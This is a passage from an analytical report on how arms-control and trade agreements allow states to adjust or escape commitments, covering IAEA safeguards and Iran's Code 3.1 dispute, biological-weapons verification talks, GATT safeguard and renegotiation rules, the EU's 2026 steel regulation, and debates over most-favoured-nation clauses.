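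Supporters of the protocol mostly accept that joining is voluntary. South Africa, which concluded its protocol in 2002, takes this view but wants every state to join. Draft wording for an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, likewise described joining as each state's sovereign decision and the protocol as legally binding once in force.

The other objections are weaker reasons to do without the protocol. The joint agency with Argentina mainly checks declared material, so both sets of inspectors can miss undeclared material. The protocol's rules on restricted access were written to protect secrets like those at Resende, although Brazil may doubt that they are enough. The complaint about disarmament is harder to answer, because non-nuclear states found the promises they won in 1995 hard to enforce once they had given up their leverage. But a nuclear programme that is hard to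 verify also puts a state's neighbours at risk, and they have no control over American or Russian arsenals.

Brazil has lost little by staying out of the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but accepted a regional arrangement like the one between Brazil and Argentina as an interim alternative. Egypt, by contrast, objects to taking on further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT, so no concession on inspection procedures would satisfy it.

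### Smaller revisions

The IAEA made two further changes without asking states to ratify a new protocol. One concerned countries with little or no nuclear material. Since the early 1970s, these countries had been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the procedures in a comprehensive agreement. Those that signed did not have to send the IAEA an initial inventory, and inspectors had no practical way to check that they still qualified.

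In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that the small quantities protocol was a weakness and approved a revised text. The revised text requires an initial inventory and early notice of any new facility, and it restores the IAEA's right to inspect. States that have a nuclear facility or have decided to build one no longer qualify for the protocol. Mayhew calls the change proactive because the IAEA's staff proposed it without waiting for a state to exploit the gap.

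Each state still had to accept the new text through an exchange of letters. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that Bolivia, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone did so in 2024, and that Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol. That left 15 states on the old text, nearly two decades after the Board's decision. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are keeping their commitments, but this has little effect on a government that does not trade in nuclear material.

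The other change gave inspectors earlier information about new facilities. Comprehensive agreements leave many practical details to documents called subsidiary arrangements. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, explains that one of their rules, Code 3.1, originally required a state to report a new facility, normally at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore almost finish an enrichment plant before the IAEA knew it existed. In the early 1990s the IAEA modified the rule so that states had to report a facility as soon as they decided to build it. By 2009 every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to the modified code.

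| Change | How the IAEA obtained consent | Position of a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehensive agreements to cover undeclared material (1992) | It relied on consent to the existing agreement | Bound, in the IAEA's view |
| Modified Code 3.1 (early 1990s) | Exchange of letters with each state | Keeps the 180-day rule |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | Separate agreement, which many states have to ratify | Keeps its comprehensive agreement alone |
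| Revised small quantities protocol (2005) | Exchange of letters with each state | Keeps the old text, but the IAEA draws no conclusion about it |

### Iran's attempt to take a term back

Iran accepted the modified code by letter in February 2003, shortly after other governments learned of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. In September 2009 it reported a second enrichment plant, already under construction near the city of Qom. The report was years late under the modified code but could have been on time under the original one.

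The IAEA had already rejected the suspension in 2007, citing Article 39 of Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, which allows changes to subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree. The agreement also has no procedure for suspending them. Acton adds that if Iran began building the plant before March 2007, as the United States claimed, it broke the modified code even by its own account of when the code applied.

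Iran replied that its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton considers this absurd, because the parliament had not ratified the original subsidiary arrangements either, and Iran had agreed to other changes at Natanz without asking parliament. South Asian Voices' *Iran’s Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* cites an Iranian official who in 2011 called the code "merely a suggestion".

Some lawyers outside Iran also questioned the IAEA's position. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises the disagreement. Acton treats subsidiary arrangements as binding contracts between a state and the IAEA, while the law professor Dan Joyner argues that they may have no legal force. Iran's parliament had approved a main agreement that required design information "as early as possible" before material entered a facility. On Joyner's view, a letter between officials could not turn that into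 a duty to report a facility before construction began.

The IAEA's argument that Iran could not return to the 180-day rule on its own is the stronger one. The main agreement says that subsidiary arrangements will set the deadline for design information, so Iran's parliament approved that method when it approved the agreement. The 180-day rule was also set in a subsidiary arrangement, so if such arrangements are not binding, Iran could not claim to have returned to it. The rule that a state cannot use domestic law to excuse a failure to perform also covers agreements with international organisations. Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, also found the legal attacks on the IAEA's position unpersuasive.

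The IAEA had the better legal case but did not get the information in time. Its case did give other governments grounds to act. Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to apply a specific provision of its subsidiary arrangements and to ratify the Additional Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran did not comply with most of what the resolutions required.

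The 2015 nuclear deal included the modified code among Iran's commitments. The IAEA already considered the code a permanent obligation, and repeating it in a conditional agreement gave Iran a new argument for treating it as conditional. Iran stopped applying the code in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. In a statement published by the state news agency IRNA (2024), Iran described the code as a voluntary transparency measure that it was entitled to drop because others had broken the deal.

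Iran had a much stronger case for stopping the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified, and had applied only provisionally. It stopped applying the protocol that same month, according to a timeline by the US broadcaster KVIA. In July 2025, Iran went further and suspended all cooperation with the IAEA by law (Cui, 2025, *No more cooperation with IAEA, Tehran says*).

### The biological weapons protocol

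The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits at some of them, and been able to request investigations of suspected violations.

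Pearson, Dando and Sims write in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states wanted to use Toth's text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could make it work. The talks then collapsed, Whitehair and Brugger reported in *Arms Control Today*.

The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) sets out the American reasoning. Negotiators had modelled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons require ingredients that only a limited number of plants make, and those plants are fairly easy to recognise, so inspectors can visit them all regularly. But almost any biological facility of some size could, under some conditions, work on weapons. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and their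 number and locations kept changing. Only some of the relevant facilities would be declared, inspectors would visit only some of those, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities and inspectors visit seven at random each year. If one facility housed a secret programme, inspectors would have a 0.07 per cent chance of visiting it in a given year, and they might still fail to recognise the programme. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections needed about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a programme in order to deter it.

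Mahley also argued that visits would expose too much. The layout of a production line or the capacity of a plant could reveal valuable commercial information, and a company that hid such details might attract false accusations. The United States had the largest biodefence programme in the talks, so it believed it had the most national security information to lose. In nuclear inspections, greater access can improve detection enough to justify some loss of secrecy, but the United States claimed that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information about biological weapons.

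Supporters expected declarations, visits and investigations together to make a government less confident that it could hide a programme, a more modest aim than finding every violation. Before the decision, the Arms Control Association published an argument that the text already favoured the United States on every point Washington considered critical, and that the text would complement other non-proliferation measures. The random-visit example leaves out investigations prompted by intelligence, which would have a much better chance of reaching the right building. Mahley's case against relying on routine visits is strong, but it is a less convincing reason to reject investigations too.

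The protocol might have failed even with American support. Mahley quoted another delegation's demand that members dissolve their separate export control groups once the protocol took effect. The United States and its allies probably would not have accepted that demand.

The negotiators for the Biological Weapons Convention worked by consensus, and few governments wanted a protocol without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry. The IAEA avoided this problem because its Board approved a model text and each state then decided separately whether to join. Brazil could stay out of the Additional Protocol without stopping Japan from accepting one. The IAEA could also build on its inspectors, accounts and existing agreements, none of which the Biological Weapons Convention had.

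### Renewed talks on biological verification

Members of the convention did not return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group on it and six other subjects. They urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events (2025). The following week, the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not agree even on its programme of work or rules of procedure.

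The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that another group study on-site inspections, mandatory declarations and a possible new agency. Under the draft, any measures should be adaptable so that they stay effective as threats change. The new group would report to the convention's Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Even if members adopted the whole draft, they would still have to develop and agree on the verification measures.

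CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) states that delegates working on that mandate had agreed on 93.5 per cent of their report, formally or informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. This included almost all the points on what future verification talks would cover. But agreement on individual paragraphs has no effect if the whole report fails. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India had suggested that any verification apply equally to all members. Delegates had also postponed the question of whether the new bodies would have to decide everything by consensus.

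According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia says it wants stronger verification. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called in September 2026 for a legally binding protocol with an effective mechanism for checking compliance. The United States has also shown renewed interest. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised members to focus on using this political opening rather than on analysing the proposal's details.

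The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. The group's chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, wants members to find decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, instead of waiting until 2032.

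## Safeguard clauses and tariff renegotiation in trade agreements

Trade agreements let a government depart from some of its promises without its partners' consent if it meets set conditions and accepts some loss in return. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), each government lists the highest tariff it may charge on particular products. Negotiators cannot know when they agree to these ceilings which industries will later run into trouble. If governments had no lawful way to help such industries, they might refuse the ceilings or later ignore them.

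The GATT text published by the WTO lets countries depart from their commitments in three ways. Article XIX allows temporary safeguards, Article XXVIII allows permanent changes to a tariff ceiling, and Article XXI allows exceptions for national security.

### How a safeguard works

Suppose a country has promised to keep its tariff on bicycles at or below 5 per cent. Over three years, yearly imports rise from 100,000 to 140,000 and then 180,000, and several local factories close. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which has supplemented Article XIX since 1995, requires the government to investigate before it raises the tariff. The government must announce the investigation publicly, let importers and exporters present evidence, and publish a report explaining its findings.

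Investigators must find that rising imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury, meaning "a significant overall impairment" in the industry's position. They examine sales, production, profits, employment, the use of factory capacity and imports' share of the market. Threatened injury must be clearly imminent.

Investigators must also separate the effect of imports from other causes. If local firms' sales fell by 60,000 bicycles, but 20,000 of those buyers switched to electric scooters, investigators cannot attribute those 20,000 lost sales to imports. Article XIX also requires that the surge result from "unforeseen developments" and from the country's own trade commitments. General treaty law likewise requires an unforeseen change when a country pleads changed circumstances, but that plea can end a whole treaty. A safeguard only suspends one commitment for a few years, so governments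 could risk making its conditions easier to meet.

The government may restrict imports only as far as it needs to prevent or repair the injury and help the industry adjust. A quota normally cannot be lower than average annual imports over the last three representative years, which would be 140,000 bicycles here. The restriction applies to imports from every source, in line with the MFN rule, except that small developing-country suppliers are exempt. If waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, the government can charge provisional duties for up to 200 days, but it must refund them if investigators find no injury.

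A safeguard can last up to four years. The government may extend it to a total of eight, including any provisional period, if the industry still needs protection and there is evidence that it is adjusting. The government must loosen any safeguard planned to last more than a year at regular intervals, and must review one lasting more than three years by its midpoint. After a safeguard ends, the government normally cannot use another on the same product for as long as the last one ran, with a minimum of two years. If safeguard duties on bicycles began on 1 January 2027 and ran for the full eight years, the government could not apply new ones until 2043. Developing countries can keep a safeguard for up to ten years and wait half as long before using another.

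The government must also consult the main exporting countries and try to preserve the balance of the original bargain, for example by cutting its tariff on something else they sell. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation within 30 days, the exporting countries may suspend concessions of roughly equal value. They must do so within 90 days of the safeguard's start and give 30 days' notice, and the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods can disapprove the suspension.

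However, exporters cannot retaliate during a safeguard's first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the agreement. This delay would apply to the bicycle duties. If imports had stayed at 100,000 while local production halved, they would have risen only relative to production, and exporters could retaliate in the first year. An exporter may also believe that the delay does not apply because the safeguard breaks the rules. *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT*, a legal commentary, describes a "natural tension" between the rules on retaliation and the WTO's dispute settlement procedure, which would normally decide whether the exporter is right.

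### Permanent changes and security exceptions

A government that wants to keep its higher bicycle tariff permanently can use Article XXVIII, which does not require it to prove injury. It can negotiate at the start of each three-year period, or at other times if it has reserved the right to do so or the other members authorise talks. It must seek agreement with the country that originally negotiated the ceiling and with the principal suppliers, and consult other countries with a substantial interest. The agreement may include lower tariffs on other products, since the parties must try to keep their concessions at the same general level.

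If the talks fail, the government can still raise the tariff. Those partners then have six months to withdraw concessions of roughly equal value, again with 30 days' notice. In the earlier example of A and B, B could block a rise from ten inspections to twenty by refusing to amend the treaty. Under a rule like Article XXVIII, A could make the change alone, and B could then withdraw a concession of roughly equal value.

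Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and other military supplies, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". The article sets no time limit and does not mention compensation.

| | Safeguard (Article XIX) | Renegotiation (Article XXVIII) | Security exception (Article XXI) |
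|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | Imports are causing or threatening serious injury | Nothing about injury, but it must negotiate | One of the listed situations exists |
| How long it can last | Four years, or eight if extended | Permanently | No stated limit |
| What partners can do without winning a dispute | Suspend equal concessions, often only after three years | Withdraw equal concessions within six months | Nothing under the article itself |

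The words "it considers" leave unclear whether anyone else can judge a government's claim. A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review its decision, but the panel held that it could determine whether an emergency in international relations existed. Governments could decide what their security interests were and what protection they needed, as long as they acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. The panel ruled for Russia because it found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 were such an emergency and that the restrictions met these conditions.

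In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American defence of the steel and aluminium tariffs that Donald Trump had imposed in 2018, finding no emergency serious enough to justify them. The United States replied that only it could judge its own security. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never became binding.

China had meanwhile retaliated against the same tariffs, arguing that they were really safeguards. A panel disagreed in August 2023, because the Agreement on Safeguards does not cover measures that a government takes under other articles of GATT. A government that calls its tariff a security measure can therefore avoid the time limits on safeguards and its partners' right to suspend concessions. It may still lose a dispute, but losing matters less while an appeal can stop the ruling from taking effect.

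### The price of an escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that set trade barriers each year without knowing how strong political pressure for protection will become. They find that an escape clause makes an agreement more durable and easier to reach, but that using the clause must carry a penalty, agreed in advance, that is neither too low nor too high.

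In a simplified version, a government would gain g politically by protecting an industry this year. It can keep its promise and gain nothing extra, use the escape clause and lose k, for a net gain of g − k, or break the agreement and lose L, the value of future cooperation, for a net gain of g − L. If k is less than L, it uses the clause whenever g exceeds k. If k is greater than L, it never uses the clause, and it breaks the agreement whenever g exceeds L.

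Suppose L is 10, and g is 2 in ordinary years (80 per cent of the time), 6 in bad years (15 per cent) and 12 in severe years (5 per cent). Protection costs the partner 5 a year, and the partner receives k as compensation.

| Cost of escape (k) | When the government uses the clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | The tariff promise has no effect, and the partner loses 4 a year |
| 5 | Bad and severe years | The agreement survives, and compensation covers the partner's loss |
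| 8 | Severe years only | The agreement survives, but the government gets no relief in bad years |
| 11 | Never | The government breaks the agreement in the first severe year |

If using the safeguard has a cost of 1, the agreement formally remains in force, but the two governments together lose an average of 1.9 a year compared with full compliance. At a cost of 5, they gain 0.5 a year, because the government protects its industry only when protection is worth more to it than the harm to its partner. Raising the cost to 8 reduces the joint gain to 0.35. At a cost of 11, the agreement has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

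L is fixed in the example, but in a repeated relationship it would depend on k. If the clause were easy to invoke and both governments overused it, their agreement would be worth less, and each would have less to lose by breaking it.

It also assumes that governments provide the right compensation without any check on how much political pressure they face. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies the case in which each government knows its own pressure but not the other's. A government can then exaggerate the pressure it faces to get relief. The waiting period between safeguards discourages this even without compensation, because a government that uses a safeguard when pressure is mild may not have one available when pressure is greater.

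*Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* criticises the usual assumption that political pressure comes from outside the model. Companies decide how much to spend on lobbying, and they have more reason to lobby if the government has a legal way to help them. An escape clause that is easy to invoke could therefore increase the pressure it was supposed to relieve.

Compensation for departing from a commitment is also easier to set for tariffs than for inspections. An exporter can estimate the sales it will lose to a higher tariff and ask for something of similar value. A missed inspection does the other side almost no harm if the host was complying, but may do it great harm if the host was cheating. Because the other side can't tell which is true, it has no obvious amount of compensation to claim.

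### Do escape clauses work?

Governments seldom used Article XIX before 1995. According to an archived page from the WTO, some preferred "voluntary" export restraints, under which a foreign country agreed to limit its own sales of products such as cars, steel and semiconductors. They probably preferred these deals because exporters could retaliate against a safeguard within months. Exporters had less reason to object to a restraint, which often let them charge higher prices on what they still sold. The 1995 agreement banned such restraints and made safeguards more attractive by postponing retaliation for three years. It also added the time limits.

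This history supports the idea that it matters how much a government must give up to use an escape clause, but it does not show that escape clauses lead governments to promise more. The political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested that claim in 2008 using anti-dumping laws, which let a country put extra duties on imports sold below their normal price. They found that countries with these laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. They tried to allow for the possibility that countries already intending to open their markets are more likely to pass anti-dumping laws, but such adjustments are never complete. Anti-dumping duties also differ from safeguards in that they need not apply to every exporter and require no compensation.

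Safeguards have fared poorly in WTO disputes. An UNCTAD training module from the agreement's early years counted six panel reports on them, all of which were appealed. Since then, governments defending a safeguard have nearly always lost on at least one important point. They have often failed to show that the surge in imports was unforeseen, or to separate the harm done by imports from harm with other causes. One exception came in September 2021, when a panel rejected all of China's claims against American safeguard duties on solar panels. These results overstate how many safeguards break the rules, because exporters can choose their strongest cases and never challenge many others.

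Losing a WTO case over safeguards may not deter a government much. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel, planned to last three years. The WTO issued its final ruling against them in November 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted them in December, when the European Union was about to retaliate. By then the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for 21 months, and the WTO does not make a losing government repay exporters for past losses.

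### The European Union's steel safeguard

The European Commission introduced provisional safeguard duties on steel in July 2018. American tariffs on steel had taken effect that spring, and the Commission expected exporters to send Europe the steel they could no longer sell in the United States. On 31 January 2019 it adopted a definitive safeguard, under which importers paid an extra 25 per cent duty on steel above set tariff quotas. The Commission based the safeguard on a threat of serious injury, since it had not found that such injury had already occurred.

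In 2021 the European Commission extended its steel safeguard by three years, and in 2024 by another two, to 30 June 2026. Turkey challenged the safeguard at the WTO, and in April 2022 a panel upheld some of its claims, including one against the finding that European steelmakers faced a threat of serious injury. The Commission published revised reasoning in January 2023 and kept the safeguard.

The EU could not extend the steel safeguard again by more than a few weeks, because the eight-year maximum includes the period of provisional duties, which began in July 2018. The waiting rule also prevented the EU from applying a new safeguard to the same steel until about the middle of 2034.

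The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026), which replaced the safeguard, states that European steelmakers had lost about 30,000 jobs and more than 30 million tonnes of capacity since 2018, and used only 67 per cent of their capacity in 2024. It puts global overcapacity that year at 602 million tonnes, about five times EU demand, and forecasts 721 million tonnes by 2027. It describes overcapacity as a structural problem unlikely to end soon. A safeguard was poorly suited to that problem because it is meant to protect an industry for only a few years while it adjusts.

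The Commission had proposed a replacement in October 2025. The Parliament and the Council of member governments adopted it on 17 June 2026, and it has applied since 1 July. They used Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's ordinary power to legislate on trade. The law firm CMS, in *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity*, notes that they acted outside the Agreement on Safeguards. But EU legislation cannot release the EU from its promises to other WTO members, so the EU opened negotiations with its suppliers under Article XXVIII to change its tariff ceilings on steel.

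| | Safeguard, 2018–2026 | Regulation since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on steel above the quotas | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Yearly quotas | About 35 million tonnes, judging by the size of the cut | 18.3 million tonnes |
| End date | 30 June 2026 | None |
| Loosening over time | Required | Not required |
| WTO procedure | Article XIX | Article XXVIII |

Imports held about 13 per cent of the EU steel market in 2013, and the EU calculated the new total by applying that share to 2024 consumption. It chose 2013 because overcapacity had not yet affected trade. The Commission can later set the total between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes, taking account of demand, supply shortages and other countries' trade restrictions. The Parliament or the Council can block a change within two months. As with the range for sharing missile-test data under New START, officials can adjust the number within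 these limits without reopening the main text.

The Commission must report on the regulation by 30 June 2028, evaluate its effectiveness a year later, and repeat both at set intervals. Neither the report nor the evaluation can end the quotas. If the evaluation shows that European steelmakers no longer need protection, the Commission may propose a change, but the Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. Under the earlier safeguard, protection ended unless the Commission could justify extending it, and it could not last more than eight years.

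The time limit therefore did not reduce protection for European steel, because the EU replaced the expiring restriction with a permanent and much tighter one. The limit did affect what the EU had to offer in return, since a permanent change under Article XXVIII gives suppliers a claim to compensation. A supporter of time limits could call this a success because the EU could no longer present a lasting policy as a temporary emergency measure. A foreign steelmaker that had planned on the safeguard ending in 2026 was worse off than it would have been under another extension.

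The EU tried to limit the damage to its free trade partners. These countries supply about 80 per cent of its steel imports, and it reserved half of the new quotas for them, according to WAM's *New EU steel regulation to take effect on July 1* (2026). They can also compete for the other half. An EU official estimated that their tariff-free sales would fall by 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the quotas as a whole. Only Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are fully exempt. For other free trade partners, the Commission may impose a separate safeguard on a single country's steel if the trade agreement with that country allows it. This safeguard then replaces the general quotas and the 50 per cent duty for that country.

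By the end of June, the Commission had agreements in principle with 13 countries that account for about 70 per cent of the EU's steel trade, as Finance.ua's *ЄС скорочує безмитні квоти на сталь для близьких торговельних партнерів на 33%* reports. They included Brazil, India, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and Ukraine. EU officials claimed that all 13 were satisfied with their compensation and had ruled out retaliation. These countries knew that the EU could raise its duties even if the talks failed, so they may have agreed without thinking the quotas fair.

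The remaining talks have taken longer. In November 2026 the Council for Trade in Goods gave suppliers six more months, until 1 July 2027, to withdraw equivalent concessions. WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) records that most of the members who commented welcomed the extra time. At the same meeting, China proposed a review of how governments have used Article XXVIII, since more of them now use it. Some members were open to a technical discussion, while others thought the existing guidance answered most of China's questions.

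Ukraine's position has changed more than any other supplier's. By October, Russian airstrikes had stopped production at all its major steel plants. *European Commission won't renegotiate quotas with Ukraine* (Haas, 2026) reports that the Commission planned no new talks on the country's quotas. Ukrainian exporters can carry unused quota from one quarter to the next, but only until 30 June 2027. The regulation does let the Commission consider the situation of a candidate for EU membership that faces an exceptional security threat. The Commission's first division of the quotas among countries runs only until 31 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Steel Overcapacity Regulation*, so it could adjust Ukraine's share in the next one without amending the regulation.

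## Most-favoured-nation clauses and equal treatment in inspections

A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause affects promises a government has not yet made, whereas trade safeguards and tariff renegotiation let it take back part of an existing promise. Article I of GATT requires each WTO member to extend any trade advantage it gives one country "immediately and unconditionally" to the same goods from all other members.

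### One tariff and three countries

Suppose A imports machine tools worth 60 million a year from B and 40 million from C, and charges a 10 per cent tariff on both. The table shows, in millions, the revenue A loses by cutting the tariff and the assumed value to B of each outcome. It leaves out changes in trade volume.

| Tariff on B | Tariff on C | Revenue A gives up | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
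| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 5% | 0% | 7 | 1 |

Without an MFN clause, A will cut its tariff on B alone if B offers concessions worth at least 3, and B will offer up to 6. If they settle on 4, A gains 1 and B gains 2. But A can then give C a zero tariff in return for concessions worth more than 4. B would then have conceded 4 for a benefit of 1. If B expects this, it will offer A no more than 1, and they will not make a deal.

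With an MFN clause, A must give B any lower rate that it gives C, so B can safely offer something in return for a tariff cut. But C also gets B's 5 per cent rate. A loses 5 from the cut, and B will offer at most 4 because it gains no advantage over C, so A needs at least 1 from C. C would benefit from the cut, but it gets the lower rate whoever compensates A, so it has reason to offer as little as possible. With dozens of small suppliers, each can hope that the others will compensate A.

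This free riding matters less when one country dominates the market. If B supplied 95 million of the 100 million, C would receive only 0.25 of the 5 that A gives up. In 2009, the economists Rodney Ludema and Anna Maria Mayda found that American tariffs were lower on goods that came from a few large exporters, as expected if free riding discourages tariff cuts.

Governments can also limit free riding by defining a product narrowly. In 1904 Germany agreed to a lower tariff on cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed each summer at 800 metres or more. Swiss cattle could qualify, but Danish and Dutch cattle could not.

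### Conditional and unconditional clauses

Suppose A lowers a tariff for B in exchange for something, and C has a most-favoured-nation clause with A. C gets the lower tariff for nothing if the clause is unconditional, but if it is conditional, C must give A what B gave, or something equivalent. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a paper the United States sent to other WTO members, traces American use of the conditional form to a 1778 treaty with France. In 1787 John Jay, then in charge of US foreign affairs, argued that if France had bought a privilege "at a great price", the Dutch could not demand it for free.

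A conditional clause would let A require a concession from C in return for the 5 per cent rate, but it would protect B less. If C later made a concession to obtain a zero tariff, B would have to make another of its own to get the same rate, and A and B might disagree about what counted as equivalent. The United States adopted the unconditional form in 1923, partly because the conditional form had done little to prevent discrimination against American exporters abroad.

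### Why members can hardly remove the clause

Most amendments to WTO rules need acceptance by two thirds of the members, and those that change members' rights or duties bind only the members that accept them. Under Article X:2 of the agreement that founded the WTO, however, changes to a few provisions, including the most-favoured-nation clause in GATT, take effect only when all 166 members have accepted them.

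The usual rule would work badly for an MFN clause. If 120 members accepted an amendment that let them discriminate, they would still have to offer their lowest tariffs to the 46 that had refused, so a member would gain more by refusing than by accepting.

Members could try to avoid an amendment by using an official interpretation or a waiver. Three quarters of them can adopt an interpretation of a WTO rule, but they may not use it to undermine the amendment procedure, and it would be hard to interpret "unconditionally" as allowing conditions. The same majority can waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances, but members must review the waiver every year if it lasts more than a year. In practice, members seek consensus on both interpretations and waivers.

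### How governments depart from it

GATT and later decisions already contain several exceptions:

- Members of a free trade area or customs union may charge each other lower tariffs if they remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them and do not raise barriers to outsiders.
- Under a 1979 decision known as the Enabling Clause, rich countries may give developing countries lower tariffs, and developing countries may exchange preferences among themselves.
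- A government may put extra duties on subsidised or unfairly cheap goods from particular countries.
- Other exceptions cover aims such as protecting health or national security.

Governments have stretched the first exception furthest. By 2025 they had more than 350 regional trade agreements in force, many of which left out sensitive products. WTO members review these agreements together and decide by consensus, so the parties to an agreement can block a finding against it. The American paper complains that other members ignored repeated US questions about these omissions. But the United States' own 2019 agreement with Japan left out tariff cuts on cars, Japan's largest export to the American market.

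The bilateral tariff deals that began in 2025 went further. That April, Donald Trump announced separate tariff rates for dozens of countries and negotiated with them one at a time. Britain accepted a rate of 10 per cent on most goods, the EU and Japan 15 per cent, and Vietnam 20 per cent. The EU also promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, without promising the same to other suppliers. When China and Brazil complained at the WTO, the United States replied that its tariffs were a matter of national security. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs, but he turned to other statutes.

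These deals recreated the problem that MFN clauses were meant to solve. GATT was supposed to protect South Korea and Japan from less favourable treatment, but the United States could still give a competing chip exporter a better rate the following month. In November 2025 South Korea therefore obtained a written statement that the United States intended to give Korean chips terms no less favourable than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade. Japanese negotiators reported a similar promise.

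In 2025 the WTO's secretariat estimated that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 per cent before the new American tariffs.

### The American case for reform

The US government first set out its case against the clause in a paper of 15 December 2025. USTR (2025) argued that governments had adopted the MFN rule in the naive expectation that every country would move towards open markets, and that countries now needed to treat their partners differently from one another. It said that two countries wanting to cut tariffs for each other had to cut them for everyone or meet one of the exceptions, so negotiations typically ended in "nothing".

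In its second paper, in March 2026, the United States asked WTO members to consider making MFN treatment depend on how open and transparent a country's market is. It also proposed agreements among smaller groups, with benefits only for the countries that joined them, and cited the Information Technology Agreement as an example of free riding. The parties to that agreement removed their tariffs on computers and related goods for all WTO members, including those that gave nothing in return.

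The example in the table supports part of this argument, since the clause can block a deal that would benefit both A and B. But the American papers say little about what happens to B when A makes its next deal. The Information Technology Agreement is also weak evidence that free riding prevents cooperation. It was to take effect only once its parties accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in the goods it covered, so outsiders could gain relatively little without making concessions of their own.

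The EU partly agreed with Washington. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* called for a debate on the role of MFN treatment and its link to reciprocity and market openness, and described the rules for renegotiating tariffs as cumbersome. But the EU wanted a reformed WTO to keep binding rules and an effective system for settling disputes, so that members would not resort to unilateral action.

Others defended the clause. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), the writer objected that the administration had not consulted Congress, which had put these principles into US law. In an article in the collection *MC14 Reactions* (2026), trade specialists Robert Wolfe and Peter Ungphakorn wanted ministers to defend non-discrimination even if the major powers could not agree on larger reforms. Trade envoys from developing countries told the Third World Network, an advocacy group,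 that the United States wanted to be free to charge them different tariffs. Small exporters have good reason to worry, because the clause gives them tariff cuts they could not win by themselves.

### The 2026 ministerial conference and after

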